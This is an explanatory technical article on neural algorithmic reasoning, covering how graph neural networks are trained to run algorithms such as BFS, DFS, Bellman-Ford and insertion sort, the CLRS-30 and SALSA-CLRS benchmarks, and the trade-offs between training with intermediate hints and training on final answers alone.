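# Training neural networks on algorithm traces or on answers alone: hints, hint-free training and the algorithms learned

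## How a graph network runs an algorithm

Neural algorithmic reasoning is a branch of machine learning that trains neural networks to carry out classical algorithms, such as finding the shortest route through a road network or sorting a list. Ordinary code already does these jobs perfectly, but *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an introductory essay in The Gradient, gives two reasons to train networks to do them. The first is that a network that has learned an algorithm may be able to handle real data, which seldom come as the clean weighted graph that a textbook algorithm requires. The second is that algorithms make very good test material, because a program can generate as many inputs as researchers need and the right answer is always known.

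The correct steps are also known, so the trainer can choose whether to train on them. The textbook algorithm whose runs produce the training data is the reference algorithm, and the sequence of states it passes through on one input is its trace. The trainer can use the trace's variables as extra training targets at every step, called hints, or train on inputs and final answers alone. Researchers have disagreed about which works better and about what the network ends up computing internally.

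### Four algorithms

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of them. An edge may carry a number, its weight.

Breadth-first search (BFS) explores a graph outwards from a source node. At each step, it reaches every unreached node that has a neighbour reached in the previous step. For each new node, it records the neighbour it came from as the node's parent, so the parent links form a tree.

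Depth-first search (DFS) follows a single path as far as it can, backs up to the last node that still has an unvisited neighbour, and continues from there. It also produces a tree of parents, but it is much harder to do in parallel because the next node to visit depends on everything visited before. Mohsenvand (2026) points out in *Attention at Absolute Zero* that finding the visiting order is P-complete. Roughly, this means that if a method could find the order in very few parallel steps, every problem solvable in polynomial time could also be solved in very few parallel steps, which few computer scientists expect.

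Bellman-Ford finds shortest paths by repeated correction. Every node v keeps an estimate d_v of its distance from the source, zero at the source and infinity elsewhere. In each round every node recomputes

d_v = min over neighbours u of (d_u + w_uv)

where w_uv is the weight of the edge between u and v. A node keeps its old estimate if nothing better turns up, and it records which neighbour gave the minimum, its predecessor. Suppose the source s has an edge of weight 5 to node a and an edge of weight 1 to node b, and an edge of weight 2 joins b to a. After one round d_a is 5 and d_b is 1. In the next round the route through b costs 1 + 2 = 3, so d_a drops to 3 and the predecessor of a changes from s to b. After k rounds every shortest path of at most k edges is correct.

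Insertion sort works through a list from left to right and inserts each element into its place among those already sorted. Starting from 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the list becomes 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

### Message passing

A graph neural network keeps a vector of numbers at every node and updates all of them at once from their neighbours. Write h_v for the vector at node v and e_uv for whatever the edge between u and v carries. One round of message passing then has three parts:

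- message: m_uv = M(h_u, h_v, e_uv)
- aggregation: a_v = ⊕ m_uv, over all neighbours u of v
- update: new h_v = U(h_v, a_v)

M and U are small neural networks whose learned weights are the same at every node. The operation ⊕ takes the maximum, sum or mean of the messages in each coordinate, so it accepts any number of messages and their order does not matter. The same network can therefore run on a graph of ten nodes or ten thousand.

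This computation matches the Bellman-Ford formula almost term by term. The vector h_u holds the estimate d_u, the message adds the edge weight, and the aggregation picks the smallest candidate distance (a maximum can do this once the signs are flipped).

The choice of ⊕ strongly affects accuracy on graphs larger than those used in training. *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to run BFS and Bellman-Ford together on graphs of 20 nodes, with the intermediate steps as targets. On new graphs of that size, the network with max aggregation predicted the correct final predecessor for 97% of nodes, and the one with mean aggregation did so for 93%. On graphs of 100 nodes, max aggregation still achieved 89%, while the mean fell to 44% and the sum to 37%. A sum grows with the number of neighbours and a mean dilutes the one message that matters,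 whereas a maximum depends only on the largest value. Accuracy on inputs larger than those seen in training is called size generalisation, and it is the main measure in this field because a correct algorithm works on inputs of any size.

### Algorithmic alignment

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, turned the resemblance between network and algorithm into a definition. Take a network built from n modules, and suppose that replacing each module by some exact function f_i would make the whole network compute the algorithm. Let C(f_i) be the number of training examples a module needs to learn f_i to a set accuracy with a set reliability. The network aligns well with the algorithm if

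n × (the largest C(f_i))

is small. In other words, no single module should have to learn anything hard. A graph network that learns Bellman-Ford has to learn one round, an addition followed by a minimum, and repetition does the rest. A plain feed-forward network that takes in the whole graph as one long vector has to learn the entire loop. The gap can be large even on simple tasks: for the sum of squared differences over all pairs of ℓ objects, the bound on the number of examples is larger for the plain network by a factor of order ℓ².

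Bellman-Ford is a dynamic programming algorithm, which means it solves a problem using stored answers to smaller ones. Xu and colleagues argued that graph networks align with dynamic programming in general, and *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) credits that finding with making graph networks the standard choice for learning to execute algorithms.

The theorem on alignment is limited in two ways. First, it covers modules trained one after another, each with correct labels for its own output, which is closer to training with hints than to training on answers alone. In experiments the same pattern held for networks trained end to end, but the proof does not cover them. Second, it applies only to fresh inputs drawn from the training distribution. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, observe that such guarantees offer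 little insight into larger graphs. They prove a stronger result, in which a network trained on small instances approximates the algorithm at every size, including for shortest paths. This result requires a carefully constructed training set and an extra penalty that keeps the learned function from changing too steeply. Ordinary training has neither, and The Gradient warns that an aligned network can still learn "clever hacks" that fit the training graphs without following the procedure.

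### Encode, process, decode

One round of message passing does roughly the work of one step of an algorithm. To run a whole algorithm, most systems use message passing inside a design called encode-process-decode. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) uses this design for its baselines.

The first step is to represent the problem as a graph. Bellman-Ford already takes a graph as input, but sorting takes a list, so each list element becomes a node. Each node gets a position number between 0 and 1, which preserves the order of a list and breaks ties. An encoder, usually a single linear layer for each kind of input, then turns the raw features, such as the edge weights and the mark on the source node, into vectors.

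The processor, which is the message-passing network, then takes the encoded inputs and the hidden state from the previous step, which has one vector per node, and produces a new hidden state. The same processor runs again at each step with the same weights, so that it can run for more steps when the input is larger. A stack of separate layers can't do this because it does a fixed amount of computation.

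After the last step, an output decoder turns the hidden state into the final answer. If training uses hints, a hint decoder also predicts the next state of the trace after every step, and a loss penalises its errors. The CLRS baselines feed these predicted hints into the following step, so both the hidden state and the hints carry information from one step to the next.

The network also needs a stopping rule. Veličković and colleagues in 2019 trained a separate small network to output a probability of termination. The CLRS baselines run for as many steps as the reference algorithm took, even at test time, so a network trained without hints may still be given the length of the trace.

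The network's design does not guarantee that the hidden state after step t encodes the trace's state at step t. A hidden state commonly has 128 numbers per node, far more than are needed to store a distance and a pointer, and if every node can exchange messages with every other, a single round can do the work of many sequential steps. Conversely, one step of the algorithm may take several rounds in the construction studied in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), where the network works on individual bits.

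### CLRS-30 and SALSA-CLRS

Most results in the field come from one benchmark, CLRS-30. It is named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, whose textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* supplied its thirty algorithms. These include algorithms for sorting, searching, dynamic programming, graphs, strings and geometry. The designers began with 94 candidates and dropped those for NP-hard problems, those that need more memory than can be attached to the input, such as merge sort, and those that output a number, because scores on numerical answers would depend on how a network represents numbers.

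Shortest-path problems could be kept because their answers were reformatted as pointers, one from each node. In Bellman-Ford, each node points to its predecessor on the shortest path, and the source points to itself. The distances appear only in the trace and do not count towards the score. In BFS and DFS, each node points to its parent. In sorting, each element points to the one before it in sorted order, so the answer for 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 is that 5 points to 4, 4 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1, and 1 to itself.

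Training inputs have at most 16 nodes and test inputs have 64. The score is micro-F1, which for pointers is the share of nodes that point to the right place. In the first baselines, by Veličković and colleagues, a message-passing network with max aggregation scored above 90% on nearly all of eight representative tasks at the training size. At 64 nodes it averaged 51% over all thirty tasks, with 99.9% on BFS, 92% on Bellman-Ford, 20% on insertion sort and 7% on DFS. Mohsenvand has since trained a single network on all thirty tasks, without hints, to an average of 97.20%, against 96.64% for the network of *FloydNet* (2026), the best published before it. Both networks keep a vector for every pair of nodes instead of one for every node.

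CLRS-30 lets every node send messages to every other node and marks which edges belong to the input graph. The computation grows with the square of the number of nodes, which makes very large tests impractical. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) introduced a sparse successor in which messages travel only along the graph's own edges. It has six algorithms: BFS, DFS, Dijkstra's shortest paths, maximum spanning tree, and two from distributed computing. Many of CLRS-30's thirty algorithms can't be adapted to this sparse setting, because their pointers may lead to nodes that are not neighbours. *MINAR* (2026), a study of the circuits inside such networks, counts seven that can. Training graphs have at most 16 nodes, as in CLRS-30, but test graphs have up to 1,600 and are of three kinds: random graphs like those in training, "small-world" graphs with local clusters, and Delaunay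 graphs, which are flat triangulated meshes.

Results on the larger graphs depend heavily on how they are scored. On random graphs of 1,600 nodes, the three baseline networks of Minder and colleagues, trained without hints, give 98 to 99% of nodes the right BFS parent, but they get the whole graph right in fewer than one case in 200. An error rate of 1% leaves about 16 wrong nodes in a graph of that size. BFS is an exact procedure, and a program that got 16 nodes wrong on almost every run would count as broken. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) also reports high node accuracy and poor graph accuracy for existing methods on Bellman-Ford.

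Node count is also an incomplete measure of a graph's size. On Delaunay graphs of 1,600 nodes, the same BFS networks find only 40 to 56% of the parents. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) measured the distance from the source to the farthest node in the benchmark's graphs. In the random graphs, the average rises only from 2.6 hops at 16 nodes to 4.1 at 800, while in Delaunay graphs of 800 nodes it reaches 17. Good scores on large random graphs are therefore weak evidence that a network can keep a search going for many steps.

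### What counts as learning the algorithm

When someone reports that a network "learned Bellman-Ford", the phrase can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a network runs an algorithm if it gives the **same outputs** as the reference algorithm on every input. Benchmarks test this on a finite sample of inputs, which cannot establish it for all sizes. No general method could establish it either, because deciding whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function is undecidable. A proof may still be possible for a particular network with enough structure.

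Even a proof of that kind would not settle which algorithm the network runs. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, are different algorithms that perform the same function, as *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* puts it. CLRS-30 contains four sorting algorithms (insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort) that have identical correct answers and differ only in their traces. Starting from 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the first round of insertion sort gives 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, while the first pass of bubble sort carries the 5 to the end and gives 2, 4, 3, 1, 5.

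A graph network can take an even shorter route. The element just before v in sorted order is the largest of the elements smaller than v. If every node receives messages from all the others, one round with max aggregation can find it. A network that did this would sort lists of any length without ties, and its outputs would always match those of insertion sort, even though it never inserted anything. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) therefore do not accept a correctly sorted output as evidence that a model executed insertion sort.

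A stricter standard, **same states**, requires the network to pass through the states in the reference algorithm's trace, in order. For ordinary algorithms, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) describes a similar standard called behavioural equivalence, which requires the same states, the same starting states and the same rule for moving between them, and calls it a very fine relation. *Behavioural Theory of Reflective Algorithms I* (2020) mentions a looser form that requires only the same runs. A network's states are vectors, so the comparison needs a fixed map from each hidden state to a state of the algorithm. This map must be simple, because if the hidden state still contains the input, an arbitrary map could run the algorithm by itself and every network would meet the standard.

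The two standards already gave different results in the 2019 experiments, where Veličković and colleagues scored BFS both at the last step and as an average over all steps. On graphs of 100 nodes, a graph attention network, which weights each neighbour's message by a learned score, marked 99.97% of nodes correctly at the last step but averaged only 92% over all steps. Three of the seven kinds of graph in the test (ladders, grids and trees) are connected, so BFS eventually reaches every node, and marking nodes too early doesn't lower the score at the last step.

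The most demanding standard is **same mechanism**, which requires that the network's states also play the same causal role in producing the answer as the algorithm's states. A hidden state might contain a perfectly readable copy of the Bellman-Ford distances that the network doesn't use to produce its answer. Reading out the distances, however accurately, wouldn't reveal this, but changing them and seeing whether the answer changes would. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a framework for such tests, which treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models and checks whether interventions on one have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the other.

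The usual test is an interchange intervention. In the three-node example, a ends up pointing to b because d_b is 1 after the first round. Researchers would run the network on a second graph, where the edge from s to b has weight 10, and copy the part of the hidden state that supposedly stores d_b after round one from the second run into the first. In the algorithm, overwriting d_b with 10 gives the route through b a total weight of 12, so a still points to s after round two. If the network uses that part of its hidden state as d_b, its answer for a should also change from b to s. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness.

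Faithfulness, or how closely a network's internal computation matches the reference algorithm, is thus a matter of degree and can vary separately from accuracy. The one-round sorter would be perfectly accurate but not faithful at all. Conversely, a network may follow Bellman-Ford closely, including the distances it stores, and still name wrong predecessors on a large graph because small errors in those distances change which of two nearly equal paths looks shorter. Interchange tests, like benchmark scores, cover only the inputs tested, so a perfect result on graphs of 16 nodes does not show how the same network behaves on graphs of 64.

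## Supervising every step with hints

The most direct way to push a network towards the reference algorithm is to train it on hints, the variables of the algorithm's trace, such as the current parent of every node in a search. Veličković and colleagues made hints a central part of the CLRS benchmark because, they argued, a small set of inputs and answers may not be enough to identify the algorithm behind them. One alternative to hints is to train a separate network for each subroutine and join the trained parts. Networks built this way have generalised perfectly to larger inputs, but somebody has to know how to divide up each new task. Hints are a compromise, because the network still trains as one piece and researchers can later reuse its weights on a task whose steps nobody has written down.

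### A breadth-first search, step by step

One example is a BFS from node A on a five-node graph with the edges A-B, A-C, B-D, C-D and D-E. The trace has two hints for every node: a mark that shows whether the search has reached it, and a pointer to its parent. At the start, only A has the mark, and every node points to itself.

| After step | Reached | A points to | B points to | C points to | D points to | E points to |
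|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | A | A | B | C | D | E |
| 1 | A, B, C | A | A | A | D | E |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | A | A | A | B | E |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E | A | A | A | B | D |

In step 2 the search could reach D from either B or C. The benchmark breaks such ties by choosing the node with the smaller position number, so D points to B. As in Bellman-Ford, the source keeps pointing to itself. The last row of pointers is also the final answer.

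Training on the answer alone would give the network five targets for this graph, one pointer per node. The hints add ten targets per step, or thirty in all. Only eight of the thirty differ from their value one step earlier, so much of following a trace is learning to leave values unchanged.

### The loss and one training update

Every hint has a type, which determines how the network predicts it and how training measures the error. The reached mark is a yes-or-no value, and its loss is binary cross-entropy. For a parent pointer, the decoder scores every node and turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct node's probability. For a number, such as a distance in Bellman-Ford, the loss is squared error. Hints can also belong to edges or to the whole graph.

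The total loss for one input is then

L = L_out + Σ_t Σ_i ℓ_i(predicted hint i after step t, true hint i after step t)

where L_out is the loss on the final answer and ℓ_i is the loss that suits the type of hint i. In practice the two parts need balancing, because a long trace contributes many more hint terms than a short one. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, average the hint losses over hints and steps before adding the output loss.

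Suppose after step 2 the network gives B a probability of 0.6 as the parent of D, and C a probability of 0.3. The loss on that pointer is −ln 0.6, about 0.51. If the two probabilities were swapped, the loss would be −ln 0.3, about 1.20, even though the path through C is just as short, so the network has to learn the tie-breaking rule along with the search.

At step 2 of the example, the encoder in Ibarz and colleagues' network turns the current inputs and hints into vectors, and the network adds together the vectors for each node. The network receives the inputs again at every step, a technique known as recall, so the hidden state doesn't have to preserve them. The processor combines the summed vectors with the hidden state from step 1 and runs one round of messages. B and C are now marked as reached, so their messages can signal to D that the search has arrived. E's only neighbour, D, was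 unmarked when the step began, so E should not change.

The hint decoder then reads the new hidden state and predicts all the marks and pointers after step 2, and the loss compares them with the third row of the table. These predictions, right or wrong, become the current hints for step 3. After step 3, the output decoder produces the final pointers. Backpropagation through all three steps computes how each weight affected the total loss, and training updates the weights once per batch of 32 such runs.

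The length of the trace sets the number of steps in training, as in testing, so this example takes three. Traces in the same batch often differ in length, so the software of Veličković and colleagues pads the hints to the length of the longest trace and records each true length so that it can ignore the padding during training. Training also takes longer when the reference algorithm is slow. The first CLRS baselines each took between one and thirty hours to train on a single graphics processor, depending on the algorithm.

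### Teacher forcing

Early in training, most predicted hints are wrong, and each step builds on the previous step's errors. Teacher forcing prevents this by feeding the true hints into the next step instead of the network's predictions. The first CLRS baselines did this with a probability of 0.5 at each step. Ibarz and colleagues explain that without it, losses tended to grow without limit when the trace contained numbers. In Bellman-Ford, for example, a distance that is much too large goes back through the encoder and into the next step's sums, and the squared error grows faster than the error.

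The drawback appears at test time, when there are no true hints to feed in. Suppose the network fails to mark D as reached in step 2. During training with teacher forcing, step 3 may receive the correct mark anyway, so the network learns to attach E to D from a correct state. At test time, step 3 receives the state without the mark, and the network has had too little practice continuing from incorrect states. Larger inputs usually have longer traces, so more of these errors can accumulate.

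Ibarz and colleagues therefore removed teacher forcing altogether, so the network runs on its own predictions in training as it does in testing. To keep training stable without it, they gave the encoders for numerical hints smaller initial weights and capped the size of each gradient update.

They also changed how predictions are fed back to the network. The earlier baselines rounded a predicted pointer to a single node before feeding it back, which blocks gradients. Ibarz and colleagues feed back the probabilities instead, so step 3 would receive "0.6 B, 0.3 C" as the parent of D. Training can then use an error in step 3 to correct the hint prediction in step 2 that contributed to it.

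Restoring teacher forcing sharply reduced accuracy on the sorting algorithms and on Kruskal's algorithm for minimum spanning trees. In a network trained on all thirty tasks at once, this change mattered more than any other tested. Still, the effect depends on the algorithm. A simple string-matching task did better with teacher forcing, and so did DFS in *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković, 2023), where accuracy on graphs of 96 nodes dropped from 73% to 44% without it.

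Several of the other changes by Ibarz and colleagues also concern the fit between network and trace:

- Eleven CLRS algorithms had a hint that recorded the fixed order of the nodes and never changed. A network can memorise its values at the training size and then fail on larger inputs, so Ibarz and colleagues made it an input instead.
- They generated new training examples continuously, with 4 to 16 nodes for most tasks and, for graph algorithms, varying numbers of edges, which exposed the network to traces of different lengths.
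- They added a gate to the processor that starts out almost closed, so that a node keeps its old hidden state unless the network learns to change it. This suits traces like the one above, where most values stay the same from one step to the next.
- They let the processor compute vectors for edges by considering every possible third node. Some algorithms need this because they store values for pairs of nodes. Floyd-Warshall, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs, checks for each pair whether a route through some third node is shorter.

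For sorting, they also built a decoder that pushes the predicted pointers towards a valid ordering, in which no two elements have the same predecessor. The complete network, Triplet-GMPNN, raised average accuracy on CLRS-30 by more than 20 percentage points and became the usual starting point for later work on hints. The earlier baselines also used hints, so this gain doesn't measure what hints contribute.

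### What hints cost

A researcher has to write the hints for each algorithm. To add an algorithm to CLRS-30, the researcher lists its variables, decides whether each belongs to nodes, edges or the whole graph, and gives each a type. The researcher then rewrites the algorithm so that it records these variables at chosen moments. Two researchers could choose different variables or moments for the same textbook algorithm, and their networks would then train on different traces.

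The choice of which moments to record matters because the processor has only one round of messages per step. Veličković and colleagues tried to make every hint predictable from the previous hints in a single round. BFS already fits this rule because each step of the search moves one edge outwards. If the trace recorded only every second step, the network would have to work out in one round that the search reaches E through D, before D has been marked.

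Textbook insertion sort moves each new element left one place at a time until it fits. A graph network can compare the element with all the others at once, so the CLRS trace skips the individual moves and records only where the element ends up. For the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the trace has four steps, while the textbook version makes eight moves. The hints are the predecessor pointers, a marker on the element being inserted and another on the place where it goes. A network that matched every hint would therefore be following a condensed version of the textbook algorithm.

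A condensed trace is still sequential. Insertion sort inserts one element at a time, so a list of 64 elements takes 63 steps, each of which can introduce an error. The hint loss would not reward the one-round sorter described earlier for finishing early, because its hint decoder must still produce a partly sorted list after every step until the trace ends. But the loss applies only to the decoded hints, so the hidden state could already contain the finished answer.

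### The stack in depth-first search

Hints express one kind of DFS state badly. On the same five-node graph, starting from A and always taking the unvisited neighbour with the smallest position, the search goes from A to B, D and then C. Both neighbours of C are already visited, so the search must return to D before going on to E.

The textbook version of DFS is recursive. The visit to each node starts a visit to one of its neighbours and waits for that visit to finish. The computer tracks the unfinished visits on a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. When the search is at C, the visits to A, B and D are waiting. The stack can grow to hold as many visits as the graph has nodes, whereas a hint has a fixed number of values for each node, each edge or the whole graph.

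CLRS-30 avoids the stack by giving each node its own copy of the algorithm's variables. DFS has ten hints, nine of which have a value at every node. They include the parent pointer, the times when the search discovered and finished the node, and a colour: white for unvisited, grey for in progress and black for finished. Because C points to D, D to B and B to A, the network can always backtrack by following the parent pointers instead of using a stack.

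Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković objected that a network trained on these hints never has to save a state and restore it later, which is the essence of recursion. They rewrote the hints so that, apart from the colours, they describe only the node the search is visiting and the graph as a whole. They also added a hint for the stack operation, which is push on entering a recursive call, pop on returning from one, and otherwise nothing. When the search is at C, the new hints still give C's parent, D. Once the search is back at D, it needs D's parent, which the hints from the previous step no longer contain.

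The network has to recover that information from a real stack, which stores vectors computed from its hidden state. To make the network use the stack, Jürß and colleagues stopped passing the ordinary hidden state from step to step, since it could have held the parents of all the nodes. They also collected the answer during the search by writing each parent into a table, instead of decoding all the parents after the last step.

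The version with a separate stack at every node, trained on graphs of up to 32 nodes, found every parent correctly on graphs of 96 nodes. The design of Ibarz and colleagues scored 54% on the same test. A network with the new hints and the table of answers, but no stack or hidden state, still reached 73% on the large graphs, although it did much worse than the older design on small ones. Jürß and colleagues attribute most of the improvement on large graphs to the new hints and the way they collected the answer. The reference algorithm was DFS in every case, so how a researcher writes down a trace can matter a great deal.

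### Requiring the same next step

Most networks use hints only as extra targets. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (2023), Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues observed that this improves how closely networks follow the trace more than it improves the accuracy of their final answers. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, uses the trace to teach the network which parts of the input it can ignore at each step.

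The idea is easiest to see in a bubble sort that works from the left. On the list 2, 1, 3, the first step compares 2 with 1 and swaps them. On 2, 1, 5, 3, the first step is the same, because it doesn't involve the extra 5. On 2, 5, 1, 3, the first step instead compares 2 with 5 and leaves them in place.

In general, Bevilacqua and colleagues divide the state at step t into a part S that determines the next step and a part C that does not. If Y is the next value of a hint, then changing C from any value c to any other value c′ should leave the prediction of Y alone:

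P(Y | S, C set to c) = P(Y | S, C set to c′)

The network receives the whole state, with no labels to distinguish its parts. The method therefore creates pairs of inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter. For BFS and most other graph algorithms, it adds a group of nodes with no edges to the original graph. In the five-node example, it could add one node F with no edges, and the search from A would still reach the same nodes in the same order. For algorithms based on DFS, it picks a step at which the search first enters some node and attaches new nodes with larger position numbers to that node. The search tries smaller numbers first, so everything up to the chosen step stays the same.

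Training then compares the network's internal vectors on the two inputs. In the BFS example the correct hint after step 2 is that D points to B, and the network computes a vector for each possible parent of D. Let p be the vector for the pair (D, B) in the original graph and p′ the vector for the same pair in the enlarged graph. Let q′ stand for the vectors of the wrong pairs in the enlarged graph, such as (D, C) and (D, F). The loss for this hint is

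−log [ exp φ(p, p′) / Σ exp φ(p, q′) ] + α × KL

where φ measures how similar two vectors are and the sum runs over all the wrong pairs. The first term is small when p resembles p′ and differs from every q′. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities shift between enlarged versions of the input, and α sets the weight of that penalty. This loss replaces the usual one for predicting hints. The correct hints are still necessary, because without them training could not tell which pair is the right one.

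Bevilacqua and colleagues also added a reverse hint for each pointer hint. If D points to B, the extra hint runs from B to D, so that a node has information about which nodes point to it. This change alone improved results on several algorithms, though less than the full method did.

They proved that if the vectors distinguish all hints in a way that doesn't depend on C, then the prediction of the next hint doesn't depend on C either. The theorem assumes that training has achieved this independence but doesn't guarantee that it will. The method also adds more manual work, since a person has to decide which changes to the input are harmless for each family of algorithms.

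Those decisions were not always exact. For the four sorting algorithms, the method appends elements to the end of the list and keeps the original trace. Bevilacqua and colleagues note that only insertion sort is certain to run the same way on the longer list. Heapsort, for example, arranges all the elements into a tree before it starts sorting, so an extra element can change its early steps. Yet the largest gains came in sorting, and heapsort accuracy roughly tripled. Learning to ignore irrelevant elements evidently helps, but closer imitation of the reference algorithm can't fully explain the gain, at least for heapsort.

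### Reconstructing and masking hints

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, turned to the encoder. When a network predicts a wrong hint, the usual loss does not reveal whether the processor carried out the step badly or the encoder had already lost information that the step needed. Their method, ReNAR, gives the encoder a task of its own. A second set of decoders reads the encoder's output, before the processor has run, and tries to recover the current hints. The loss becomes

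L = Σ_t (L_pred at step t + λ × L_rec at step t)

where L_pred is the ordinary loss on the next hints, L_rec is the loss on the recovered hints and λ is a weight, set to 0.1.

The usual linear encoder treats every node separately. Huang and colleagues added a round of message passing and a gate that mixes the result with the original vectors, so that each node's vector also reflects its neighbours. Without this change, the added task brought only marginal improvements on some of the tasks.

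Training the encoder to recover a hint that is present in its input teaches it to preserve that hint, but not how hints relate to one another. A variant called M-ReNAR therefore sets a random subset of all the hint values to zero and trains the encoder to restore them from the rest. It repeats this with several random subsets and averages the resulting vectors. The processor receives this average together with an encoding of the complete hints, so it still has the full state.

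This is possible in DFS because the discovery and finishing times determine a node's colour. A node with no discovery time must be white, one with a discovery time but no finishing time must be grey, and one with both must be black. In BFS, a node other than the source points to another node if and only if the search has reached it. After step 2 of the BFS trace, D points to B, so the search has reached D, but E still points to itself, so the search has not reached E. An encoder that has learned this rule can restore a missing mark from the pointer.

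With masking, the network averaged 88% on CLRS-30. Huang and colleagues describe this score as an average over the hints at every step. The best share of hints to hide varied between families of algorithms, and string matching was especially sensitive to the share hidden. Reconstruction trains the network to represent a state of the algorithm accurately, which is a different task from computing the next state. For example, an encoder could restore every hidden value in the table above while the processor still attached E to the wrong parent.

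## Training on the final answer alone

Hint-free training drops the hint terms from the loss, which leaves

L = L_out

For the five-node BFS above, training on the answer alone removes the thirty hint targets and keeps the five final pointers. The encoder, processor and output decoder stay the same, and the processor still runs for several steps. But the only targets come after the last step, so an error in step 1 can be corrected only through gradients that pass back through every later step. The intermediate hidden states can hold any information that helps the output decoder predict the final pointers.

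Training on final answers alone spares researchers the work of writing hints, and it is the only option when nobody has recorded how the answers were found. Its main difficulty is that different procedures can produce the same answers.

### Several procedures for the same answers

Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* that only 24 of the 30 CLRS tasks remain distinct without their traces. The four sorting algorithms become a single task, and Dijkstra's algorithm merges with Bellman-Ford. Two string-matching algorithms also merge, as do two algorithms for the convex hull, the smallest convex shape around a set of points. A larger training set doesn't help distinguish the sorting algorithms, because all four produce the same sorted list from a given input.

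Algorithms for different problems can also give the same answers if the training inputs are too similar. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of BFS and DFS on trees. A tree has only one path from the source to any other node, so both searches must give that node the same parent. The five-node graph from the last section becomes a tree if the edge A-C is removed. Both searches then make B point to A, D to B, and C and E to D. With the edge restored, only C's pointer differs between the two searches: BFS makes C point to A, while DFS makes it point to D. A training set of only trees would contain no pointer that differs in this way.

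Most graphs in CLRS-30 are alike because they contain each possible edge with probability 0.5. A graph of 16 nodes therefore has about 60 edges, and a typical node has seven or eight neighbours. Mahdavi and colleagues used the task of finding bridges, the edges whose removal would cut a graph in two, to show how much this similarity can hide about what a network has learned. One of their hint-free networks scored above 98% on the benchmark's large graphs, where most bridges lie on chains that hang from a connected core.

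They then built 1,000 pairs of graphs with a different structure. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined two dense clusters, which made it a bridge. The other graph had a second edge between the clusters, so the first was no longer a bridge. The network judged that edge correctly in both graphs for only seven pairs, while random guessing would have succeeded in about 250. Testing on the benchmark's graphs could not show that the network had learned a different rule from the correct one.

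Networks can also learn different rules from the same data. One CLRS task is to find which order of multiplying a series of matrices takes the fewest operations. Mahdavi and colleagues trained several networks on this task from the same initial weights, and all of them reached 99.5% accuracy at the training size. On larger inputs, some scored about 60% and others about 80%. Accuracy at the training size is therefore a poor guide to which network to keep.

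More varied training data can eliminate some of the wrong rules. When Mahdavi and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 examples per task to 100,000, the average score on large inputs rose by eight percentage points. But when several algorithms always give the same answer, the network's design and training method determine which one, if any, it learns.

### Feeding back values without targets

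Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) argue in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* that this freedom can be an advantage. A trace that handles one element at a time may poorly suit a processor that updates every node at once, and a network trained without a trace could learn a more parallel method.

They also found that the usual comparison put hint-free networks at a disadvantage. The standard hint-free version has no hints to predict, so it leaves out the loop that feeds decoded hints into the next step. Decoding values for nodes and pairs of nodes and then encoding them again amounts to an extra round of message passing, so the hint-free network loses part of its computation along with its intermediate targets.

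Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept the loop in which a decoder produces values after each step and an encoder feeds them back. They removed only the loss on these values, which therefore have no prescribed meaning. For every task they used the same format, one yes-or-no variable for each pair of nodes. They avoided the original hint formats because these could steer the network towards the reference algorithm even without a loss. For instance, insertion sort's format reserves a marker for the element being inserted.

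For a list of four elements, the loop carries sixteen values from one step to the next. The network might use them to record which element of each pair is larger, or for something with no simple description.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's second change was to remove the position number that CLRS gives every node. They did this for sorting and for other tasks whose answers they considered independent of position, but kept the positions for DFS, topological sorting and strongly connected components. Insertion sort needs positions to work through the list from left to right, but its answer does not depend on them when all the elements are different.

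An unnecessary input gives the network one more thing to overfit. Consecutive node positions are 1/16 apart in training and 1/64 apart in the large test graphs. Mahdavi and colleagues took a network that ran DFS perfectly on 16-node graphs and tested it on the first 16 nodes of 64-node graphs, with the edges between them. These graphs matched the training graphs in size and kind, but their positions ran only from 0 to 0.25, and the network no longer ran DFS perfectly.

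For tasks that do need positions, Mahdavi and colleagues replaced the evenly spaced positions in about half of the training graphs with random numbers in increasing order. The order of the nodes was then the only reliable information in the positions.

### How many steps to run

Without a trace, the trainer must also choose how many steps the processor runs. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that the length of the trace depends on the reference algorithm, so giving it to the network is a form of supervision beyond inputs and answers.

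The number of steps can affect the result. The standard hint-free network scored between 69% and 81% on the four sorting tasks, although the problem was the same in all four. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova attribute the spread to the different step counts.

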